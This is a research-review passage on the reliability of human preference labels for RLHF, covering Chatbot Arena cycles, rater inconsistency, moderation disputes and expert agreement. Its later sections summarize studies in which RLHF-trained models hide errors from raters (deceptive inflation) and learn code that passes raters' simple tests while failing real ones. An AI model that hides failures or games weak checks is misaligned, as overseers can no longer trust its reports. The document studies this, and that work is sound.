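This could happen if B and C are programs in the same familiar style, so C's fault stands out next to B, while A is in a style that raters find hard to compare with either. All three majorities are right, but A has won 120 of its 200 votes and B has won 128. The Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by total wins when every pair has the same number of votes, so it puts B first. Its fitted scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. With these scores, it predicts that B would beat A 53% of the time, but A actually wins 60%.

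The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer chose to show. With 200 votes between A and B instead of 100, the same raters would put A first.

With enough votes, anyone can check for this kind of distortion by adding the log odds around a loop of answers. If a single score per answer explains the choices, the sum must be zero. Here, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Scores can pass this check and still be wrong. If raters consistently favor short answers, for example, each answer's score includes a bonus for being short, and every loop still adds up to zero.

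### The test on Chatbot Arena votes

On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Xing started with 57,477 of these comparisons, dropped ties (31% of the total) and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic share, the part of the squared log odds that no set of scores can reproduce, was 4.2%.

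Sampling noise creates some cycles too. To estimate how many, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The average cyclic share in the simulations was 2.5%, and few reached the observed 4.2% (p = 0.008). So one score per model does not fully explain the votes, but it comes close. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise.

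The result is weaker evidence that limited attention is the cause. Xing points out that the votes combine many users and many kinds of prompt, which can produce cycles even if every user is consistent, and that the platform chose which models to pair. Coding prompts had the largest excess (8.1% against an expected 4.5%, p = 0.088), which fits with code being hard to judge. But mathematical prompts had no excess, and mathematics is not easy to judge either. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) links departures from a single score to how similar the two models' answers are, so the scale may vary between pairs even if users' attention stays the same.

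Leaving out ties also matters, because a user who sees no difference may well vote for a tie. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06, and adding rarely compared pairs made the result clearly non-significant. Of the more recent Arena votes studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". The "both are bad" votes do record something about absolute quality.

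### Response time and gaze

Xing also reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known for every trial. Individual values of β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so the same difference affected some people's choices up to six times as strongly as others'.

A choice carried 0.33 bits about the signed difference, but only 0.0001 bits about its size. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as one step of real difference. People may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning toward it, so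 this doesn't show that looking changes the choice.

Xing concludes that response time could help distinguish pairs of answers that are close in quality from pairs whose differences are hidden. The experiment doesn't test this, because it varied the size of the difference, not how well it was hidden. A rater who overlooks a bug might hesitate as long as one comparing two equal programs, or might answer quickly and confidently.

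The standard model of response times gives another reason to doubt that they can separate β from Δ. In this drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, at an average speed equal to the difference in value, Δ. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) therefore recovers Δ by dividing the average choice, coded as +½ or −½, by the average response time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses times in a similar way to learn values from fewer comparisons. But if low attention slows the build-up of evidence, the average speed is βΔ, and the division gives the same product that the choices already gave. Response times can separate β from Δ only if attention affects them in some other way.

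Trying this on real preference data would require knowing how long raters took to make each decision. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), datasets often include timestamps, though the time a rater submitted a label is only a rough guide to how long the decision took.

### Do human labels impose an error floor?

The formula for the minimum error of Cao's two-stage channel also gives the capacity needed to reach a target. To keep the average loss at 0.1 when a system must distinguish among about a million possible aims, each signal must carry at least 17 bits. In Xing's version of the argument, information from repeated labels about the same values adds up, so more labels help as long as β is above zero.

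Cao pairs this floor with a ceiling on the error and says the same capacity C governs both. The ceiling is the loss on the training data plus roughly √(K/2m), where m is the number of labels and K measures how far training has moved the model from its starting assumptions. Capacity only limits K to about mC. If K is that large, m cancels out and the added term is √(C/2), with C in nats. Once C exceeds 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, the ceiling is above the largest possible loss and rules nothing out, so the floor is the more useful bound.

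*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) makes the stronger claim that whenever human labels do not fully reveal the outcome, any model that depends on them keeps a positive error above the best achievable, however much data it has. Its main theorem assumes that all information about the outcome comes through the labels, that training finds a model that best fits them, and that every best-fitting model is worse on the true outcome than the best achievable by at least some positive gap. It concludes that the trained model has at least that gap. The third assumption already contains this conclusion, and the proof adds only that training finds a best-fitting model, which is the second assumption.

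The claim also fails for the Group B programmers, who are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes. Their individual labels are unreliable, but the most common label for every program is the correct one. A model that can tell working programs from failing ones therefore fits the labels best by being right every time, so it has no error floor. Group A's labels do create an error floor, because the model that fits them best detects tidy code and is wrong 30% of the time.

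A bias that varies between behaviors does not always lower the true payoff, contrary to another theorem in the paper. For example, if raters exaggerate how good the better answer is, their bias varies, but a model trained to please them still gives the better answer.

The data processing inequality supports only the narrower conclusion already drawn for the large-file bug, that training can't recover information missing from all of the data. Rodriguez Dominguez also proves a version of this. It is the β = 0 case in Xing's model, and it concerns what all the labels together leave out, not how noisy each one is.

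A second signal removes the floor when the signal and the label together leave no uncertainty about the outcome:

I(Y; S | L) = H(Y | L)

If the outcome is whether a program handles the customer's own files, running it on those files meets this condition. Running it on a test suite with no large files does not, because those tests can't reveal the large-file bug. A signal that adds some information, but not enough, lowers the theoretical minimum error but may not change the actual error.

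In the paper's experiments, Rodriguez Dominguez took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and scored them with a mixture of a human-feedback score and a check against the answer key. The human-feedback score alone picked the right solution 69.6% of the time, and an equal mixture did so 98.3% of the time. The key alone reached 100% because it also defined which solution was right.

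On programming problems, a signal showing whether the code was correct also scored 100% by itself. When it was mixed equally with the human-feedback score, accuracy stayed at 48.1%. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to the way the scores were rescaled before mixing.

A third set of experiments, on real human preferences, offers little support for a floor. All the reported accuracies were between 35% and 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

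### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can still split unevenly between two options when they can't see the difference. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only a log of what an AI agent did and fill in the rest from their beliefs. In its main example, the agent installs software and can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the rater has to guess whether the agent never attempted it or hid a failure.

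Raters who value outcomes identically can give opposite majority labels to the same pair of logs if they differ in how likely they think a silent log is to hide a failure. Suppose two raters both value a visible failure at −3, a hidden failure at −4 and no attempt at 0. A trusting rater thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, and so values it at 0.1 × −4 = −0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this rater prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 93% of the time. A suspicious rater who puts the chance at 90% values the silent log at −3.6 and prefers the hidden failure only 35% of the time.

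Training on the first rater's choices rewards the agent for hiding errors so that raters overestimate it, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. The opposite fault, overjustification, occurs when an agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated, for example by producing long, unwanted logs. They prove that if RLHF under these conditions settles on behavior that isn't truly the best, and the best behavior isn't among those it would accept, the agent shows at least one of the two faults. The proof assumes that the same course of events always produces the same log.

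A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for some of this. But if a successful installation leaves the same log with or without the suppression command, the developer can infer from a rater's choices only the average value of the two cases, weighted by the rater's beliefs. If the rater thinks the cases are equally likely, values of 6 without the command and 2 with it lead to the same choices as −2 without it and 10 with it, and the second set would reward suppressing errors. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF never learned the best behavior, while a version given the rater's true beliefs learned it three times. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the choices did not determine which behavior was best.

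People rarely hold a probability for every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes a belief as a list of features that the rater thinks are present. In one example, the rater misses a security flaw in a piece of valid code. If the rater notices no security flaw in any other sample either, the ratings are compatible with any attitude to security flaws, including liking them.

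Adding a sample with a visible flaw makes it possible to correct the score of code whose flaw the rater missed. If the rater gives 1 point to the code that only seems safe and −4 to otherwise identical code with an obvious flaw, a flaw must lower the score by 5 points, so the first piece of code should also have scored −4. A wrong label can therefore still be informative if someone knows what the rater overlooked. In practice, finding that out may take as much work as checking the code.

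Beliefs about what an AI will do next can also affect labels. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare a video of a simulated self-driving car driving faster with one of it driving more cautiously. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who had seen the crashes favored cautious driving more (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group after quality checks). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video beforehand, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

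The raters who had seen the crashes may have been right, since a fast maneuver is a worse example for a car that can't repeat it safely. In simulations of an agent that sometimes moved at random, Dandekar and colleagues found that labels from raters with the right belief about its reliability gave the best results in three of four settings. They recommend showing raters a representative sample of the AI's current behavior before they start labeling. A sample chosen to make the AI look good would also shift the labels.

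## Studies that repeat or vary the rating

A team without outcome data can still learn about its labels by collecting them again. It might show the same program to the same programmer a month later, or to someone else. It might also keep the same programmer but change the wording of the question, the order of the answers or the background information. The program stays the same, so any change in the label must come from something other than the program.

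When one person answers the same question twice, any difference between the answers is mostly noise within that person. Adding other raters introduces differences in skill and opinion. Changing the wording or order can shift many raters' answers in the same direction, and collecting more labels under the same wording won't remove that error.

### The most an unstable label can tell us

Suppose a programmer who approves or rejects programs gives a different answer the second time for a share r of them. If the chance of approving a given program is p on each occasion, and the two answers are independent, the chance of a change is 2p(1 − p), and r is its average over all programs. The entropy of a yes/no answer is at least 4p(1 − p) bits, so once the program X is fixed, the label L still has at least 2r bits of entropy on average. The label depends on the outcome Y only through the program,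 which gives

I(Y;L) ≤ I(X;L) = H(L) − H(L|X) ≤ 1 − 2r bits

A programmer who changes 10% of their answers can therefore provide at most 0.8 bits per label, and one who changes 40% can provide at most 0.2 bits. Programmers who remember their first answers and repeat them will look more consistent than they are, so the calculated limit will be too high, but it will still be a valid upper limit.

Repeating the rating sets only an upper limit on how much information a label carries about an outcome, so it can show that the label carries little but not that it carries much. A programmer who approves all tidy code and rejects the rest never changes an answer, so the formula gives a limit of one bit, but in the earlier example tidiness carried only 0.12 bits about whether a program worked.

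### Asking the same person twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries. One of the answers drew on stored details about the participant. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

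If all the other repeats were reversals, a single choice could carry at most 0.36 bits about which answer would serve the user better. This figure is only a rough estimate, because some people may have switched to "about the same", which the form allowed. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences because the slight ones seemed unstable. But with so few comparisons, a 15-point gap would arise by chance about one time in six.

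People can also be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two AI answers were. When they saw a pair again in the opposite order, no score moved by more than one point. But Krippendorff's alpha between raters was only 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Allowing a one-point shift is lenient on a five-point scale, but the result still suggests that raters had different ideas of what "similar in meaning" required, which more careful rating wouldn't fix.

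Averaged preferences are much more stable than single choices. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences between AI answers containing advertisements, with and without a label identifying the ad. The researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the preferences from each. Split-half reliability was about 0.97 in both conditions. An error shared by most raters would appear in both halves, so it would not lower this figure.

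### Inconsistent ratings in two preference datasets

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent scores in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for AI replies, and PluriHarms contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a request to an AI model is. They used a language model to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

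Neither figure is a reliable estimate of noise. For PRISM, the main text reports 683 similar pairs, but an appendix reports 43,933 at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, each scored by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs one request was more harmful than the other, so a rater who noticed the difference could count as inconsistent.

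The other three pairs provide better evidence because they asked for the same thing in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. For two requests about how to look for security flaws in an app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes largely cancelled out and the averages were 48 and 49. Two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 80 and 65, so the wording shifted the group's scores as a whole. One person scored them 100 and 0. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between the reactor requests.

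Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 44 cases from PRISM into four types. In each case, a person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points.

| Type | Cases | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
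| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the item or the task | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that just repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement |

These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings, so they don't imply that 57% of all preference labels reflect no real preference. The researchers also relied on their own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content when they sorted the ratings. They put all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the first group, largely because they could think of no reason to prefer one such reply over another. A rater might have had a reason, since the same "You're welcome" can follow a good conversation or a frustrating one.

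### Does filtering remove noise or a different view?

The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests. To identify these raters without repeated items, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this variance by the variance expected from random sets of the same person's scores, and counted raters with a high ratio as inconsistent.

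The filter might remove someone who scores five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 and would give the same scores next month, because their ratio can be high. It would keep someone who gives all five an 80, since their ratio is zero, even though we can't use those scores to tell which request is worst.

To find the effect on majority labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, the label changed for 17 requests when panels came from only the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from only the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines these two counts, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the label for about 11% of requests. Some borderline requests would also get different labels from two random panels drawn from the same pool,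 but the researchers don't report how many.

The two halves' average harm scores differed by 13.2 points, and the less consistent raters were more permissive. The paper's abstract describes this difference as the shift caused by filtering, but removing half the raters would move the overall average by only about half as much (6.6 points).

Ghafouri and colleagues see the gap as evidence that inconsistency biases harm labels downward. Random answers alone could produce it. If two people both think a request deserves 80, but one of them answers at random 40% of the time and averages 50 on those answers, that person's overall average falls to 68. But the less consistent raters may also believe that fewer requests are harmful and judge each one on its details, in which case the filter removes people who hold a real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, income and other traits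 barely predicted the ratio, so the filter probably doesn't exclude one demographic group, though people with the same background can still disagree about harm.

Asking the removed raters to score the same requests again would help settle this. If they gave the same permissive scores, the filter was removing a view they hold. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and estimate that this would add about 5% to the cost of labeling. They leave open whether filtering by their ratio would produce a better reward model.

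### Changing what raters believe

In the driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, people had different background information. Some had seen the car crash beforehand, and others had seen it drive well. The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the probability that the one who saw the crashes gave the more cautious answers is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other person did.

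This kind of influence wouldn't show up if the same people repeated the task with the same beliefs, because each group could give identical answers a week later and still differ from the other group.

Filtering also makes this result harder to interpret. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the checks, which required them to prefer good driving strongly and with extreme confidence. Participants took these checks after watching the first video, and the analysis used only their most confident answers. If watching a crash changed who felt extremely confident, the groups may have differed partly because of who remained in them.

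### Correcting moderation scores for disagreement

Platforms often train a classifier on the majority label for each comment and then test it against other majority labels. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) examined how many individual people would agree with the classifier's decisions. They compared those decisions with each person's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked many times. Their main example was the Jigsaw dataset, in which 4–10 people judged whether each of 1.8 million online comments was toxic. The dataset includes about 100,000 repeat labels.

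1. Group comments by how many raters called them toxic, and find how often people changed their own answer in each group. For comments that 55–60% of raters called toxic, this was 29.1%.
2. Convert this into a flip rate, the chance that one label differs from the person's primary label. Solving 2p(1 − p) = 0.291 gives p = 0.176.
3. Remove the flips from the observed split. If six out of ten raters called a comment toxic, the corrected share is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65.
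4. Draw ten labels per comment from the corrected split, and score the classifier against each of them.

The published example lists 54% toxic and 28% non-toxic and discards the remaining 18%, which gives about the same split.

ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. A popular classifier had an ROC AUC of 0.973 against the majority labels, but only 0.726 against the corrected labels, which also count the people whom the majority outvoted. Its recall, the share of toxic labels that it matched, fell from 0.83 to 0.50.

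Gordon and colleagues also scored an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority answer. On comment toxicity, it reached an ROC AUC of 0.734, which they describe as the best possible. No classifier could be more accurate, but one that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could achieve a higher ROC AUC. The majority answer matched 63% of the corrected labels for the credibility of articles and 99.7% for the meaning of a word in context.

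One test of the method used 2,662 cases in which someone had labeled the same comment at least three times, with that person's most common answer as the primary label. The correction moved measured accuracy 27% of the way toward the value based on those primary labels, and ROC AUC 36% of the way.

Later work has tried to use disagreement between raters to make decisions. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes "jury learning", a 2022 method that predicts each rater's label separately and lets the user choose whose views should count. Their own system predicts which posts Reddit moderators will disagree about and sends those to a panel. In simulations on a toxicity dataset, sending a third of cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them did. On a smaller dataset based on a real community's rule, reaching that level required sending 60% of cases.

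### Disputes among Reddit moderators

Koshy and colleagues also summarize two audits in which moderators of large Reddit communities judged old comments again. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% of comments in one audit and 23% in the other. Their new judgments differed from the original decisions 26–28% of the time.

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) used moderation logs containing 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 communities over the five years ending in November 2022. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions on it. Actions on disputed cases made up 13.5% of the total, which they round to one case in seven. But each disputed case involves at least two actions, and the logs cover about 3.7 million comments, so at most 8% of comments were disputed.

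In 87% of these disputes, a bot acted first and a human last, usually to restore a comment that the bot had removed. For example, a keyword filter for racism removed a comment in which the writer jokingly called themselves a "europoor". The paper's figures for disputes between humans are hard to reconcile. Humans alone account for 54% of the actions in disputed cases, yet only 8% of disputes begin and end with a human.

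Researchers also can't calculate an agreement rate like an audit's from a log, because many comments never get a second look and a moderator who reverses a decision can often see the original one. The moderators who reversed a colleague had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators, but senior moderators may simply have more authority.

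The researchers measured how hard cases were to decide using pointwise V-information, the per-item measure from Ethayarajh and colleagues, with a comment's text as the input and the final decision as the target. A low value means the text helps little in predicting the decision. On a sample of 24,000 cases, disputes between humans had lower values than undisputed human decisions. Disputes involving bots, which were far more common, had higher values, so the paper's general claim that disputed cases are inherently harder holds only for disputes between humans.

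Language models showed the same pattern. The best one had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 on disputes with bots and 0.51 on disputes between humans. Guessing would score about 0.5, since approvals and removals were equally common in the sample. But the models saw only the comment and the community's description and rules, while moderators could also read the surrounding conversation. The models were scored against the last action in the log, which is another label and may be wrong.

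### Separating errors from differences of opinion

When two raters disagree, both may have good reasons, or one may have misread the question. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, tried to tell these cases apart. Four raters decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose more than one label for each of 500 items, and explained each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

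A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation. One item paired a statement that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" with a statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater had called this a contradiction but later rejected that explanation, since a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other raters still accepted the explanation.

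On 188 items, at least one person rejected one of their own explanations. By the stricter definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Removing the self-rejected labels raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only those that most of the other raters accepted raised it to 0.69. The second increase is partly automatic, because the rule removes labels that other raters disagree with. Items still had an average of 1.28 acceptable labels, so some disagreement remained.

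The raters saw everyone's explanations before judging their own, so some may have given up a reasonable view because the others argued better. Raters may also accept a bad argument that they all share, for example if four programmers all explain that a program works because it is neatly organized. The items came from a set on which earlier raters had disagreed, so errors are probably less common elsewhere. The two rounds took about 41 hours per person, or 20 minutes of work per item, which makes the method more practical for checking a sample than for labeling a whole dataset.

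### How well experts agree about AI work

In recent studies, agreement between raters of AI output ranges from none to nearly perfect. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation, such as reports produced by people or AI models. They spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed with each other 71% of the time. In *MKA* (2026), which also tests AI models on professional tasks, raters checked the work against a list of pass/fail criteria and agreed 99.8% of the time. Specific criteria leave raters less to judge, but someone still has to choose criteria that indicate whether the work is useful.

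In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated AI analyses of lung cancer data. Their scores had an intraclass correlation of −0.15, meaning they showed no agreement beyond chance. The scores differed by an average of 0.67 points, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of AI system under study. Agreement was much higher in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), where nine people scored 300 AI answers and their scores had an average correlation of 0.97. Agreement was intermediate in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), where experts judged whether text was politically neutral, with an alpha of 0.72 on the test set.

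These figures use different statistics, and they also depend on how much the items vary, because reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that is stable. If rating errors have a variance of 1, answers that range from terrible to excellent might have a stable variance of 9, which gives a reliability of 0.9. Similarly good answers with a stable variance of 0.25 would have a reliability of only 0.2. Agreement can therefore fall as AI models improve and their answers become more alike in quality, even if raters are as skilled as before.

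GDPval's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts. The grader is therefore a fairly close substitute for another expert's opinion, but neither percentage measures how often the preferred work would have served a client better.

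## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Some researchers check whether each answer is correct before anyone rates it, for example by running a program against a large set of tests. They hide the result from the raters and then compare each label with it. This design only works for tasks whose answers someone can check.

### Ratings before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used this design to test whether people can judge a model's answers as well after RLHF as before it. In the first task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 3,700 words and argued for its answer. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the second task, a model wrote a program for a difficult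 coding problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked and could run it on their own inputs.

The answer key for the passages came from several readers who had no time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model during training for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. They trained two question-answering models, one with a reward model built from earlier ratings of similar answers (the task-specific reward) and the other with one built from Chatbot Arena votes (the general reward). Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after training, without knowing which model had written each answer.

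Approval rose in all three setups, while correctness hardly moved. The rows on wrong answers cover only questions that both models got wrong.

| | Programming | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 14.3 points | 6.0 points | 9.4 points |
| Rater error before training | 31.3% | 42.9% | 40.8% |
| Rater error after training | 45.7% | 58.5% | 48.2% |
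| Wrong answers approved before | 29.6% | 41.0% | 46.7% |
| Wrong answers approved after | 47.9% | 65.1% | 70.2% |
| Bits per label before | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Bits per label after | 0.005 | 0.02, in the wrong direction | 0.001 |

The last two rows give the information in bits, calculated as 1 − H₂(error rate), which assumes that half the answers are correct and that raters err equally in both directions. For programming, the label carries about a twentieth as much information after training as before. With the task-specific reward, the bit count rises slightly, but only because raters are wrong more often than right after training.

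With 250 questions, each error rate has a margin of about six percentage points, or somewhat more allowing for the small number of raters. The programming labels after training could therefore carry between 0 and about 0.03 bits, but the fall from 0.10 bits is larger than this uncertainty.

The assumption of balance suits the question-answering task, where the models were right about half the time, but not the programming task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that about 35% of the initial programming model's programs were correct. If we use that base rate both before and after training, and apply the table's approval rates to all wrong programs, the information falls from 0.09 to 0.007 bits, so the conclusion still holds. At that base rate, rejecting every program without reading it would give an error rate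 of 35%, lower than the raters' 45.7%.

How much information a label carries therefore depends on the model that wrote the answers as well as on the rater. A developer who measures it before training has to measure it again afterwards, using the new model's answers.

Before training, a faulty program usually failed the first test that a rater wrote. After training, faulty programs often passed all three to five of the rater's tests, and one such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their tests. None of this requires any intent to deceive, because rewarding a model for passing simple tests removes the failures those tests reveal and leaves the ones raters tend to miss.

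### Would more raters have helped?

Wen and colleagues report that two raters' judgments of the same program correlated at 0.63, and that a rater's judgment correlated with correctness at 0.49. By the attenuation bound, a label with a reliability of 0.63 could correlate with the outcome at up to √0.63 ≈ 0.79. The observed 0.49 is well below this, so the raters agreed about something other than whether the program worked.

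Dividing by the square root of the reliability estimates what the average of a very large panel would achieve:

0.49 / √0.63 = 0.62

The average of three raters' labels would already have a correlation of about 0.56 with correctness. One rater's label explains 24% of the variance in correctness and an unlimited panel's average explains 38%, so most of the variance would remain unexplained however many raters the developer hired. One likely reason is that the raters used simple tests. Passing the two simplest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the ratings, higher than that of actual correctness.

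The calculation treats the full test set as a perfect record of the outcome. If the test set's reliability were 0.9, the ceiling would rise to 0.65. The correlation of 0.49 may also be too high, because an error rate of 31.3% on balanced items implies a correlation of only 0.37. After training, an error rate of 45.7% implies a correlation of 0.09, and if raters still agreed with each other as much as before, even a panel with unlimited raters would reach only about 0.11.

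### Objections to the founding study

In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, error rates rose for nine of the ten programming raters and for 71% and 76% of raters in the two question-answering setups (p = 0.049, 0.003 and 0.003), so the result did not come from a few gullible recruits. It did not come from reduced effort either, since raters used the full three minutes for both question-answering models, and on the trained model's programs they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

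Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the correct answers. Correctness then improved, and raters' approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna and colleagues object that the flaws in the reward were unrealistic. The software cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward models were never given the passages. A model trained this way can only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward setup with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the passages cut again, the newer model stayed close to chance, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

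Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings and reran only one of the three setups. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answer length, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if this explained most of the result for that task.

A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power, and that a reward model that can't see the passage imitates people who have no time to read long documents.

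The critique is a good reason not to treat the size of the effect as typical of RLHF, but the measurement is still valid. The same raters, with the same time limits, were less accurate on the second model's answers, whatever had gone wrong in its training.

The study was also limited to two tasks and to small models, with about seven billion parameters. The three-minute limit was far too short for raters to read 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" responses as rejections, so some of the errors on right answers reflect doubt rather than a mistaken belief. The experiments below use newer models, longer time limits or more expert raters, but they don't compare the same model before and after RLHF.

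### Confident style and plausible mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed that an answer's tone affects whether raters notice its errors. They gave language models hidden instructions to write in either an authoritative or a cautious, uncertain tone. One group of online workers marked errors, another scored overall quality, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

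The workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the workers marked more in the cautious ones. Ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality scores. This may partly be because better answers sound more confident, but that explains the error counts less well, because the researchers had deliberately changed the tone of those answers.

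Workers' general impression of an answer also affects how they rate its specific qualities. When the researchers paired a prompt with an answer written for a different prompt, workers correctly marked the answer as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it. Asking about accuracy and relevance separately therefore doesn't guarantee that workers judge them separately.

Plausible errors in code can mislead programmers. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are short lines of code that check whether a function's result is right. Older OpenAI models wrote the assertions, half of which were wrong. For example, one was meant to check whether a list contains two numbers that are close together, but it skipped pairs of equal numbers.

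Programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, so each label carries 0.04 bits of information about whether an assertion is correct. An approval raises the chance that an assertion is correct from 50% to 59%, and a rejection lowers it to 35%. The programmers' average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions, so it did not show that their judgments of the incorrect ones were less accurate.

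Adding an AI-written explanation of the assertion did not improve accuracy overall. People were less accurate with a poor explanation than with a good one, and more confident with a poor explanation than with none (4.25 against 3.99). Ten developers who thought aloud as they worked often compared the assertion with the function's description phrase by phrase, a check that a wrong assertion can pass if it echoes the description.

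### More time, practice and expertise

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people on two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, people without special knowledge were right 55% of the time before getting any help. In the second, ten people who spent about 20 minutes per question searching the web, with no AI, averaged 73%, with individual scores from 50% to 90%. For balanced questions, the rise from 55% to 73% is a rise from 0.007 to 0.16 bits per answer, but the two studies used different people and different sets of questions.

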